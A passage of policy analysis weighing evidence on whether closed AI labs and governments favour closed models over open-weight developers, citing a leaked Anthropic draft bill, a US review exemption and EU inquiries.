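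Evidence about the incumbents' intentions is mixed. Masnick reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not sign the open-weight letter at first. OpenAI and Google signed within days, after their absence attracted attention, leaving Anthropic as the only one of the three that had not. In October, someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought the bill put the company's business interests first, but his objection was that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases harder to stop. A weak bill could benefit Anthropic in several ways, but it would be an odd choice for a company trying to drive out open-weight rivals.

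Governments have not consistently favoured closed companies either. The White House's voluntary review reportedly exempted open-weight models at first. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering models made by US companies. In Europe, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, which both mainly sell access to closed models, about safety incidents.

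Closed companies may have a larger advantage in getting to comment on a rule before it is final. Stan made this kind of complaint about the White House framework. Slater sees a similar problem in state legislatures, where open-source projects need both technical and legal experts to get a bill changed, and many have neither.
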